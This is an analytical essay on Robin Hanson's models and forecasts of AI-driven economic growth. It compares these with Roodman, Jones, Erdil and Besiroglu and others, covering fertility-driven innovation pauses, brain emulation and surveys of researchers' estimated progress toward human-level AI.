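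Hanson ran his own test by fitting both models to the data up to 1900 and projecting growth over the next century. The sum model projected a 35-fold increase, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES model projected only a 22-fold increase, because it placed the start of industrial dominance in 2060. Its estimate of the new doubling time, 6.4 years, barely differed from its estimate using all the data. Hanson concluded that his estimates of growth rates are more reliable than his dates. But the industrial revolution was well under way by 1900, so the test is little evidence of whether the models can predict a growth mode that has not yet appeared.

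The years since 2000 are a harder test, and the CES model has done poorly. Its formula weights two modes equally when they are the same size. The model has industry overtaking the older economy in 2020, so world product should by then have been doubling about every twelve and a half years, and speeding up. In a later post, *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson reports that it has doubled every 24 years on average since 1980, and every 20 years since 1961. Growth has slowed, though his preferred model predicted that it would accelerate. The sum model's steady doubling time of 15 years is also too short, though by less. Hanson could reply that world product has always deviated from the fitted curve for centuries at a time. His data do show this, but such long deviations make the model hard to refute within a lifetime.

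Hanson used archaeology to test his model against prehistory. Many scholars once believed that modern human behavior appeared suddenly about 50,000 years ago, which would be a revolution missing from his model. *Testing My Growth Model* cites newer finds that point to gradual change. Hunters in South Africa were making stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained objects typical of much later villages. These finds count against a sudden leap, but they fit the view that growth has sped up continuously, without separate modes, as well as they fit his model.

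### One accelerating curve

That rival view is older than Hanson's. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population in which the growth rate rises with population, and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. The actual growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half.

The economist Michael Kremer gave such curves a causal explanation in 1993. More people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology feeds still more people. According to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Kremer adapted a model by the demographer Ronald Lee and tested it on population estimates with proper statistics, which nobody else in this small literature had done. Hanson accepts that this feedback exists. In the 2008 essay he wrote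 that growth slows as innovators use up the easy ideas, but speeds up because a larger economy can explore more ideas.

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted an accelerating curve to world product. In its simplest form,

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is world product, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to the economy's size. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is above 0, each doubling comes faster than the last, and the curve reaches infinity after a time of 1/(B × current growth rate). AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives an example of this kind, with B between about 0.5 and 0.75. With B at 0.5, an economy growing 1 percent a year is 200 years from infinity.

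Roodman added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention in one century affects all later ones. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, he estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In his model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. In a plainer account for Open Philanthropy, he gave a 95 percent range of 16 years on either side of 2047.

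Roodman does not predict infinite output, which is physically impossible. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. It might grow explosively, with AI as the most likely cause, or collapse if it destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources.

Roodman also tested his curve by fitting it to the data before a given date and checking whether the next figure was surprising. The economy of 1820 was larger than in 95 percent of the histories he simulated from 1700, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. This supports Hanson's belief that the industrial revolution was a real break. The four figures since 1990 were all surprisingly low. On a simple curve with B at 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047, output would have been growing about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. World product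 actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7 percent a year. The slow growth of recent decades is a problem for Roodman's curve as well as for Hanson's modes.

Hanson had tried a curve that goes to infinity, but it fitted much worse than his own models. Its average error was 10 percent, and it implied an infinite economy in 2004. But Roodman's basic curve has only three adjustable numbers, and a model with eight should fit better even if history had no separate modes. Roodman also objects that the sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that every mode existed from the start, including among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. With a doubling time of 909 years, farming would have begun as a fraction of one farmer with more than 600 zeros after the decimal point. Hanson's paper suggests a more sensible reading, in which a new mode becomes possible only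 once the economy is large or dense enough, but his formulas contain no such threshold.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed this debate, doubts that the ancient data can settle it. He thinks we know too little about growth before modern times to say whether it rose steadily, and that economic history gives less reason to expect an explosion than proponents of that view suppose. The sources of the data support his caution. De Long's population figures back to 10,000 BC come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which Kremer had also used. The compilers wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Since the rival models share much of their data, an error in the early figures could distort all of them.

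The fitted date also depends on the period chosen. AI Impacts found that the growth trend from AD 1 to 500, when extrapolated, reaches infinity somewhere between 1700 and 2000. The trend from 500 to 1000 reaches it in about 2100, and the trend from 1300 to 1950 reaches it in the late 20th century.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, had relied on Roodman's projection to argue that this century may be the most important in history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he considers what would follow if Garfinkel was right. He writes that the obvious replacement for a smooth curve is a series of growth modes, and that extrapolating those modes as Hanson does also leads to a dramatic acceleration this century or slightly later. He grants that there is no strong reason for the modes to follow a regular pattern, and calls Hanson's forecast a best guess if they do. He adds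 that standard growth theory predicts explosive growth if machines take over both research and production, regardless of what happened in ancient times. Losing the smooth curve would therefore weaken his argument somewhat but not overturn it.

This answers the objection that steady growth is normal and that any forecast of a break needs very strong proof, since under either model growth was far slower than today for nearly all of history. It is a weaker answer to Garfinkel's doubts about the data, because steady growth rates within each mode are as hard to verify in prehistory as steady acceleration. The agreement between the two extrapolations also adds little support, because both assume that whatever sped up growth in the past will do so again.

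### AI as the cause

Hanson's equations give a date and a speed for the next growth mode but don't refer to AI, and he picks the cause separately. Someone applying the model in 1400 could have forecast a faster mode without knowing that it would involve steam engines. In his IEEE Spectrum essay, Hanson wrote that such a speed-up needs "an unprecedented and remarkable enabling tool" and that human-level machine intelligence "would do nicely." In *AI Risk Again* he calls an economy dominated by AI the most likely cause, because fully automated factories could already double their own output in months. The 2000 paper mentions advanced nanotechnology as another possibility.

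Hanson did propose a way to look for the cause. In his interpretation, a new mode starts as a small sector of the old economy that already grows as fast as the whole economy later will. His candidate for the industrial era was science, where the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. World product took around a century to double at that time. For the next mode, he pointed to computer hardware, which had been doubling every year or two, much faster than the economy but dozens of times slower than the two-week doubling his model predicted. If hardware is the source of the next mode, his own test puts that mode's growth toward the slow end of his 1998 range.

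The model is also of limited use for forecasting AI because it does not include a cause for the faster growth. If some other technology made the economy double every few months, Hanson's growth forecast would be right even without human-level AI.

### Falling fertility and the innovation pause

Hanson has since found a reason to think growth will stop before any new mode begins. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* he assumes that people find innovations at a rate proportional to the size of the world economy. Because birth rates are falling, he expects world population to peak in about thirty years and then shrink. In a reversal of Kremer's feedback, he expects the falling population to shrink the economy and slow innovation.

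He estimates how much innovation is left by imagining that the economy grows as usual until the peak and then declines forever. Let D be its doubling time before the peak, H its halving time afterward and Y its yearly output at the peak. A declining economy produces a finite total, Y × H/ln 2, even over infinite time. An economy that kept growing would produce Y × D × (2^(T/D) − 1)/ln 2 in T years. Setting the two equal gives

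T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

T is the number of years of normal growth that would yield as much innovation as the entire decline. Hanson uses 23.9 years for D. If women have 1.48 children on average, he reckons that population halves every 60 years, which makes T 43 years. Adding the 30 years before the peak gives a total of 73 years' worth of innovation. At 1.05 children, the halving time is 30 years and the total falls to 58. At 1.68 children, he uses a halving time of 120 years, which gives a total of 92. However, his other two cases imply that population stays level at 2.1 children per woman. On that assumption, the halving time at 1.68 would be closer to 90 years and the total would be about 85. South Korea and Hong Kong are already below 0.8 children per woman.

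These are years of progress at the current pace, and the later ones would be spread over centuries of decline. Hanson expects innovation to recover only well after fertility does. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he says he used to expect rapid growth by default, but now expects several centuries of decline and stalled innovation, starting in about 40 years. He expects population to rise again through closed, high-fertility groups such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, who lose little by rejecting new technology.

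Human-level AI is the main way to avoid this decline, since machines that are cheap enough could replace the missing workers and inventors. Hanson thinks it will be "quite a challenge" to build it in time. He has also long said that human-level AI needs at least another century of progress at current rates. If he is right, none of his three cases leaves enough innovation to reach it, and it would have to wait until population and research recovered, perhaps hundreds of years from now.

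The result depends heavily on when the decline begins. A guest on the Clearer Thinking podcast cited United Nations projections in which world population peaks in 2084, roughly sixty years after Hanson made his estimate, rather than the thirty in his middle case. If the rest of that case stays the same, this leaves about 103 years' worth of innovation, just over the century he called the upper limit.

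Population may also be a poor stand-in for the number of innovators. Economists writing for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, accept that falling fertility could hold back innovation but argue that innovation also depends on people's education and skills, and that policy and institutions can soften the effect. A world with a shrinking population could train a larger share of its people as researchers. Hanson anticipates this argument, arguing that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation with little success. One of his readers objected that innovation has mostly made population growth possible, rather than the reverse, and that better institutions could produce more innovation even with a population a tenth the size.

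The pause affects a forecast of AI only if human-level AI still needs many years of progress. Even Hanson's most pessimistic case leaves 58 years of progress, so someone who thinks ten or twenty more are needed can accept every number in his calculation without changing their forecast.

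## Why cheap machine workers would speed up growth

Hanson's growth equations don't include the cause of the next speed-up, but he argues separately that cheap human-level AI would produce one. He told the magazine Return that a typical factory turns out as much value in a few months as it cost to build. If factories could make everything needed to build and run more factories, the economy could double every few months with the technology we already have. But factories can't make workers, and a human population takes decades to double. Machines that did the workers' jobs would remove that limit, because factories could make them too.

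In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that an economy of brain emulations would double every few weeks. He bases this partly on past changes in growth mode and partly on how long today's factories take to duplicate their own mass.

One factory's quick payback is weak evidence about a whole economy. Much of the value of what a factory sells comes from steel, parts and electricity bought from other firms, which need mines, furnaces and power stations of their own. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, value the capital stock of the United States at $70 trillion, or two to three years of the country's output. If Americans consumed nothing and put all their output into copying that capital, with enough machine workers to staff the new capital, doubling it would take nearly two years. An economy of machines might double faster, since it could run its factories day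 and night and would need few new houses, but it would have to be several times faster to double in a few months.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* adds that physical growth would start slowly. A company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one, but it would take years to get from the first perfect humanoid robot to the millionth.

### Machines that first help workers, then replace them

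Hanson announced a formal version of the argument to a mailing list in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). The full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, tries to explain how machines could have raised wages so far and still end up lowering them. Its main equation gives the economy's output, Y:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including people's education. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when its input rises by 1 percent. Labor is the number of human workers, H, plus the number of machine workers, U. A machine worker and an ordinary computer have the same price, P.

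While computers are expensive, nobody buys machine workers, because a computer earns more by helping people than by doing a person's job. The wage is then α × Y/H, so it rises with output per person. As P falls, firms buy more ordinary computers and each new one adds less, until a computer earns just as much as a substitute worker. From then on, competition ties the human wage to the cost of the machine:

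wage = P × (interest rate + yearly rate at which P falls)

The second term covers the value a machine loses as newer ones get cheaper, which its buyer has to recover. If the interest rate is steady, wages now fall as fast as computer prices.

The growth rate changes at the same point. Let *a* be the yearly growth of general technology, *h* the growth of the human population and *p* the rate at which computer prices fall. Then

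growth before machine workers = (*a* + α*h* + γ*p*) / (1 − β − γ)

growth with machine workers = (*a* + (α + γ)*p*) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Human population growth drops out of the second formula, because machines supply all the extra labor. Falling computer prices now have a much larger effect, because they make both labor and computing cheaper. The denominator also shrinks, because investors can add to every input.

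Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with technology growing 1 percent a year and population 1.5 percent. Computer prices halve every two years, so *p* is about 34.7 percent. Before machine workers, growth is (1 + 0.375 + 0.69)/0.48, or 4.3 percent. With them, it is (1 + 9.36)/0.23, or 45 percent. The first three rows of the table are Hanson's own cases, and the last two apply his formula to slower declines in computer prices.

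| Case | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machine workers, prices halve every 2 years | 45% | 18 months |
| The same, but people keep a fifth of labor's former share | 31% | 27 months |
| Machine workers, prices halve every 5 years | 21% | 3.4 years |
| Machine workers, constant prices | 4.3% | 16 years |

In the last row, machines can do every job but never get cheaper, and growth settles at the same rate as before. Nearly all of the increase in this model comes from assuming that machines for every kind of work get cheaper as computers do. That assumption suits work done on a screen better than work done by hand, because a robot also needs motors, joints and a frame. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of about $100,000 for a spot-welding industrial robot, and they find it hard to predict how far such costs will fall.

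Hanson calls his estimates conservative, and in some respects they are. He assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output. Raising the exponents by 20 percent weakens that assumption and cuts the doubling time to under six months. He also holds the pace of technical progress fixed, however large the economy becomes. But his estimates are less conservative in assuming that machines appear the instant someone pays for them and never wear out.

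Hanson tried a version in which technology improves with experience, so that faster production brings faster progress. In that version, moving less than 4 percent of labor's share from people to machines cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving slightly more makes growth accelerate without limit. A result that sensitive is hard to use as a forecast, and he went back to the simpler version for the rest of the paper.

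Hanson also modeled a gradual switch to machine workers, since a sudden switch in every job is unrealistic. He ranked jobs by how large an advantage people have over machines, from smallest to largest. Machines do every job up to some point in the ranking, and that point rises as computers get cheaper. Suppose the human advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22 percent a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years. The number of machine workers per human would rise 27-fold in that time.

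In all these versions, the number of machines grows faster than output, so income per machine falls. People can still get rich if they own a fixed share of the capital, but those who have only a wage would do badly. Hanson writes that wages might fall below what a human needs to survive.

In a 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson explained why he looks to labor for the next speed-up in growth. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, while farming, mining, energy and construction are each a small part of the economy. He no longer saw advanced nanotechnology as a likely cause, because it would only make capital cheaper for manufacturing, which was less than 10 percent of US output.

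In the essay, Hanson gives three reasons why growth would rise. First, factories can make machine workers far faster than people can raise and educate children, which he thought could double or quadruple growth without any other change. Second, computing costs fall faster than the economy grows. Third, a larger, faster-growing computer industry would improve its products more quickly. His formal model strongly supports the second reason and, in the version with learning, the third. It gives little support to the first, as the case with constant prices shows. Hanson also points out that machines would only need to do most important mental work about as well as people do, not become smarter than them.

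### Copying a brain

In the same essay, Hanson compares the jobs that people do best to dry land and the jobs that machines do best to a rising sea. Usually machines take over a few jobs at a time, which raises the value of the others. In the 1920s, for example, mass production of cars raised the pay of machinists and designers and lowered that of saddle makers. But if many jobs lie at almost the same height, a small rise in the sea floods them all. Hanson expects this to happen if the cheapest smart machines are brain emulations, because a copy of a person would be roughly as good as people at most tasks.

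Hanson had described brain emulation in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994). Programmers can move software to a new kind of computer without understanding how it works, if they understand the language it is written in. Similarly, engineers might copy a brain into a computer by learning how each small part responds to its inputs, without knowing how the parts add up to a mind. The copy would already have the original's skills, so a firm could train one contract lawyer and make thousands more as fast as factories could build the hardware. In the 2008 essay, Hanson guesses that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

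In a talk transcribed as HOPE English's *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers*, Hanson says brain emulation requires three technologies: cheap, fast parallel computers, scans that show which brain cells are where and how they connect, and computer models of how each type of cell turns input signals into outputs. He said none was good enough yet. He still thought emulation was slightly more likely to come first than written software with human abilities, because at past rates of progress the software might take centuries, and he doubted that a grand new theory of intelligence would shorten the wait. *The Age of Em* assumes that when emulations arrive, other AI will be less than halfway to human abilities.

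In 2026 that order looks very unlikely. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Its summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, so the computers on Hanson's list are no longer the chief problem. Mapping a brain's wiring cost about $16,000 per neuron in 1986. The cost has fallen since and may reach $1 by around 2030, but even then mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost tens of billions of dollars. Recordings of neural activity come close to covering a whole brain only in tiny animals such as worms and fruit flies.

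The report's project lead writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that the first emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, with mice and humans later. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* roughly estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and that parts for the microscopes alone would cost $1 billion to $2 billion. Nobody has equipment on that scale. Language models, by contrast, already do many kinds of paid mental work, and AI companies plan to use them to develop their successors.

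Hanson's growth argument holds despite this mistake, because his equations apply to any machine that can replace a worker. It is less certain that machines would take over many jobs all at once. Language models are much better at some tasks than at others, so such machines may leave people with a scattering of essential jobs for some time. Economists who doubt that growth will explode rely heavily on that possibility.

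### How far the remaining human tasks hold growth back

Most growth models support Hanson's view that growth would speed up if machines could do everything. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 percent a year. He starts from Kremer's feedback between population and technology, which broke down in the late 19th century, when richer families began having fewer children. If AI systems could do research and other work, more output would again lead to more inventors, and growth could accelerate as it did before.

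According to Erdil and Besiroglu, growth keeps accelerating if two percentages add up to more than 1. The first is the percentage by which output rises when all machines, including machine workers, increase by 1 percent. The second is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 percent. The best estimate they found for the second is 0.32, so the first has to exceed 0.68. Hanson's cautious exponents put the first at 0.77, which is enough.

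Their model also allows growth to pass 30 percent a year with no technical progress if a machine worker costs less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. With *s* at 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000. They estimated that the hardware needed to match one human brain would cost about the same at 2023 prices, leaving out the robot body. If a brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, the hardware would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all its output. But they also estimated that hardware prices halve every 2.5 years, which would make up a tenfold difference in a little over eight years.

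Economists don't expect such fast growth when they are asked about growth without any mention of AI. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert was 90 percent sure that growth in output per person would average under 5 percent a year until 2100. The survey showed them growth rates from the 20th century and did not ask about extreme outcomes, so it is weak evidence of what they think machine workers would do.

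The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, called monthly doubling of the economy the craziest claim in *The Age of Em*. He argued that zoning, regulation and scarce natural resources would each get in the way. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that the same argument could have ruled out farming and industry. He said that obstacles probably delayed both but people eventually overcame them, and that the first city or nation to remove such obstacles might come to dominate the world. This is a fair answer to the claim that such growth is impossible, but it doesn't show how long the obstacles would last.

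Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, makes the objection more precise in *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He accepts that AI may speed up growth but expects "weak links" to slow the process. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet we are not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of such tasks.

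He and Hanson differ over how tasks combine. In Hanson's model with many jobs, each job always receives the same share of spending. If machines do nine-tenths of the jobs and keep getting cheaper, output can grow without limit even while the last tenth stands still. With weak links, the jobs left to people take up more and more of the spending, and they put a ceiling on output. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate the ceiling for the case where machines do their tasks in unlimited amounts and all human workers move to the rest:

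largest possible rise in output = *f*^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

Here *f* is the fraction of tasks that machines cannot do, and *r* is a negative number that measures how poorly one task can replace another. If *f* is 0.1 and *r* is −1, output can rise 100-fold. If *f* is 0.25 and *r* is −2, which they consider pessimistic, output can rise 8-fold.

Even an 8-fold rise would be the largest boom in history if it came quickly. Growth would average 30 percent a year if the rise took eight years, but about 5 percent if it took forty. The dispute is therefore mostly about how fast machines take over tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu add that automating the last tasks matters most, because each one automated removes one of the few remaining bottlenecks. If machines took over the same number of tasks every year, growth would be slow at first and very fast at the end.

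Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) finds that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. A summary of their talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes about half of past growth to automation. This supports Hanson's basic mechanism, in which the economy gains by moving work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. But 3 percent is far below the yearly fall in computer prices that Hanson assumes. If the price of machine workers fell only 3 percent a year, his formula would give growth of about 8 percent.

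The resulting forecasts are much slower than Hanson's. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in Jones and Tonetti's projections AI makes output only 4 percent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become visible some time after 2100. If all machines improve as fast as computer chips have, growth in their model reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor himself expects at least 30 percent because he thinks automation will come sooner. The model's forecasts therefore depend heavily on how fast machines are assumed to improve. A rate estimated from decades of tractors, machine tools and office computers may be a poor guide to AI that helps design its successors.

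*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. Better technology in one research field helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years when machines do all software research and 5 percent of the research and production work elsewhere. Bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as machines take over tasks fast enough. The model therefore does not refute Jones, who expects machines to take over tasks slowly.

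Laws could also slow them down. Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI to the machines of the industrial revolution, which England tried to keep to itself from the 1780s to the 1840s by banning their export and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines and blueprints anyway, and the government gave up. They argue that natural resources would not limit growth soon, since the available land and sunlight leave room for output to grow about a hundredfold. They consider nine objections and rate each as unlikely or very unlikely to stop explosive growth. But because there are nine, and no one has tested growth models under such conditions, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about 50 percent, even if AI can do nearly all work. They report that Davidson's tentative figure was 30 percent.

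### A bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026, supporters of the two views bet on a nearer date, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen $25,000 each, that US output per person would grow at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against them, and Andrew Ho $200,000. At these four-to-one odds, the bet favors MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent.

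Under the terms, winning requires official inflation-adjusted output per person in some quarter to be at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession does not count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. Machine workers could multiply much faster than output, as they do in Hanson's model, so counting them would hide the growth in output per human.

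Growth of 15 percent is above the 13 percent that Jones and Tonetti's fastest case reaches in 2040, but only a third of the rate in Hanson's example. If Moll's side wins because AI still cannot do most jobs in 2033, the result will be little evidence of what happens once it can. Hanson expects human-level AI to arrive late, which puts him on Moll's side, but he would expect anyone who bet on 15 percent growth after its arrival to win easily.

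## Asking researchers how far their field has come

To estimate when human-level AI will arrive, Hanson asked AI researchers how far their fields had come. He got the idea in the summer of 2012 at a conference on probability in AI, his former specialty. From the talks, he guessed that the field had moved 5 to 10 percent of the way from where it stood about twenty years earlier to human-level ability. He had noticed no acceleration, and he thought progress had even slowed over thirty years, because the computer scientist Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance.

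A few others at the conference with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. Over the next five years, Hanson kept asking researchers he met at conferences, workshops and private events what share of the distance to human ability their subfield had covered in the past twenty years, and whether progress was speeding up. He wanted them to judge the field as people had conceived it twenty years before, so that they couldn't look back and count only the topics that had gone well.

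### About fifteen answers

If a field covers a share *s* of the distance in twenty years and continues at the same pace, the whole journey takes 20/*s* years, and the time left is

years left = 20/*s* − 20

A share of 5 percent leaves 380 years, 10 percent leaves 180, and 20 percent leaves 80. The last column of the table applies this formula to each answer, counting from the year Hanson reported it.

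| Year | Researcher | Field | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few others | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
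| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given | 380 |
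| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

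In 2014, Peter Norvig of Google gave an answer that does not fit the table. He said speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, while deeper question answering still had far to go. He added that machines already found far more of the pages relevant to a search query than people could.

Hanson based his estimate of a century or more on the first few of these answers. In *The Age of Em* he wrote that half of AI's subfields would take about two to four centuries to reach human-level ability. He expected a broadly capable AI to take even longer, since it would probably need that ability in most of them.

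That last step matters a great deal because the answers are so far apart. Human-level AI is thousands of years away if it depends on the slowest field on the list, but Cardie's answer implies it will arrive in 2093 if language is the only hard part.

Researchers in neighboring fields also disagreed about how far those fields had come. Kautz agreed with Faltings that constraint satisfaction was already past human level, but Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, thought her field had covered 10 percent of the distance to human level and was slowing down. They may have had different tasks in mind, such as solving a stated puzzle and working out what the puzzle is. Cardie's and Kautz's estimates for language differed by a factor of two. Meese studies human vision, so it isn't clear what reaching human ability would mean in his case.

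These disagreements show a weakness in treating the survey as an outside view. The twenty years are on record, but each researcher has to guess how far the field still is from an ability that no machine yet has. Hanson used this guess in place of a guess about a date, but it is just as hard to check.

### The same question in a larger survey

In 2016, AI Impacts and several academic collaborators put Hanson's question to machine learning researchers in a formal survey, the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. They asked respondents to consider three levels of progress in their area: where it was when they started working in it (A), where it was at the time of the survey (B), and where it would need to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks studied there (C). Respondents estimated what fraction of the distance from A to C the area had covered. They also said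 how long they had worked in it and whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of that time.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (HLAI is human-level AI) extrapolates both sets of answers from 2020. It assumes that each field continues at its average past pace and that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level.

| Answers used | Median years from 2020 | Date |
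|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey, 2012–2017 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all 107 usable answers | 36 | 2056 |
| At least 20 years in the field (8 people) | 142 | 2162 |
| At least 10 years in the field (38 people) | 86 | 2106 |
| Under 10 years in the field (69 people) | 24 | 2044 |

The figure of 372 years is less exact than it looks, because it comes from a single answer of 5 percent given in 2012. At that rate the whole distance would take 400 years, of which twenty had passed by 2012 and another eight by 2020. An answer of 6 percent would have given 305 years. The 2016 figures also leave out four people who said their area had already covered the whole distance or more.

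Experience accounts for much of the gap between the two surveys. Hanson suggested the comparison in an email to AI Impacts, noting that he had only asked people with at least twenty years in a field. Applying the same limit to the 2016 answers shrinks the difference from tenfold to less than threefold, but leaves only eight people, too few for a reliable median.

Veterans might give longer times for several reasons. Most of the progress may have come recently, so that newcomers have seen only the fast part. Newcomers may also be too easily impressed. The arithmetic could also contribute, if people tend to answer with a round number without thinking much about how long they have been in the field. An answer of 10 percent after five years implies 41 more years from 2020, while the same answer after twenty years implies 176.

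The two surveys also covered different areas of AI. AI Impacts notes that Hanson's list included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody named in the 2016 survey. That survey went only to machine learning researchers, whose part of AI was then advancing fastest. Even among them, answers about broad areas such as "deep learning" implied 32 years to human-level ability, while answers about narrow ones such as robotics implied 44. The shorter time for broad areas is odd, since human-level machine learning in general should include human-level ability in each part.

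Hanson may have influenced the answers he got, since some people answered after hearing him speak. Before the larger survey existed, Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, pointed out in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (2015) that his method was conversational and that the answers agreed with his own views. She was trying to explain why researchers said thirty or forty years when asked directly for a date, while the answers Hanson collected implied centuries. One explanation she suggested was that asking for a date prompts the overoptimistic inside view, while asking about past progress prompts the more accurate outside view.

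The 2016 survey is evidence against the suggestion that asking about distance by itself makes people more cautious. It included questions about dates as well as distances, and the median answer to the most direct date question was 2056, the same year as the extrapolation. Hanson's long times are probably due more to whom he asked, and when, than to the form of his question.

### If progress does not follow a straight line

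Hanson's formula assumes that a field covers the same amount of ground every twenty years. Suppose instead that a field's ability doubles every five years and now stands at 10 percent of human level. It will reach 20 percent in five years, 40 percent in ten and 80 percent in fifteen. The time to 100 percent is

5 × log₂(100/10) = 5 × 3.32 ≈ 17 years

Twenty years ago the same field stood at about 0.6 percent. A veteran answering Hanson's question would say it had covered a little over 9 percent of the distance since then, which the straight-line formula turns into 192 more years. A colleague who joined five years ago saw the field rise from 5 percent to 10, which extrapolates to 90 years. Both describe the past correctly, but the forecasts drawn from their answers are far off. The example also reproduces part of the pattern in the 2016 survey, in which more experienced people gave answers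 that implied longer times.

The result holds even if doubling is slow. If ability doubles every twenty years, a field now at 10 percent was at 5 percent twenty years ago. It would take another 360 years to reach 100 percent if progress were linear, but 66 if ability kept doubling at the same rate.

Hanson did ask whether progress was accelerating, which should have revealed this. But Grace suggests that people might expect steady exponential growth and not think of it as acceleration. A researcher who sees error rates fall by the same percentage every year might well call the pace constant.

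The reports changed while Hanson was collecting them. When AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) first summarized the answers, only Dollar had noticed any acceleration. Kelley, Kautz and Legault later reported it too, and all three placed it within the previous few years. In total, four of the nine people who answered on this point reported acceleration. In the 2016 survey, 67 percent said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. Averaging over twenty years hides such a change, because the slow early years count as much as the recent ones.

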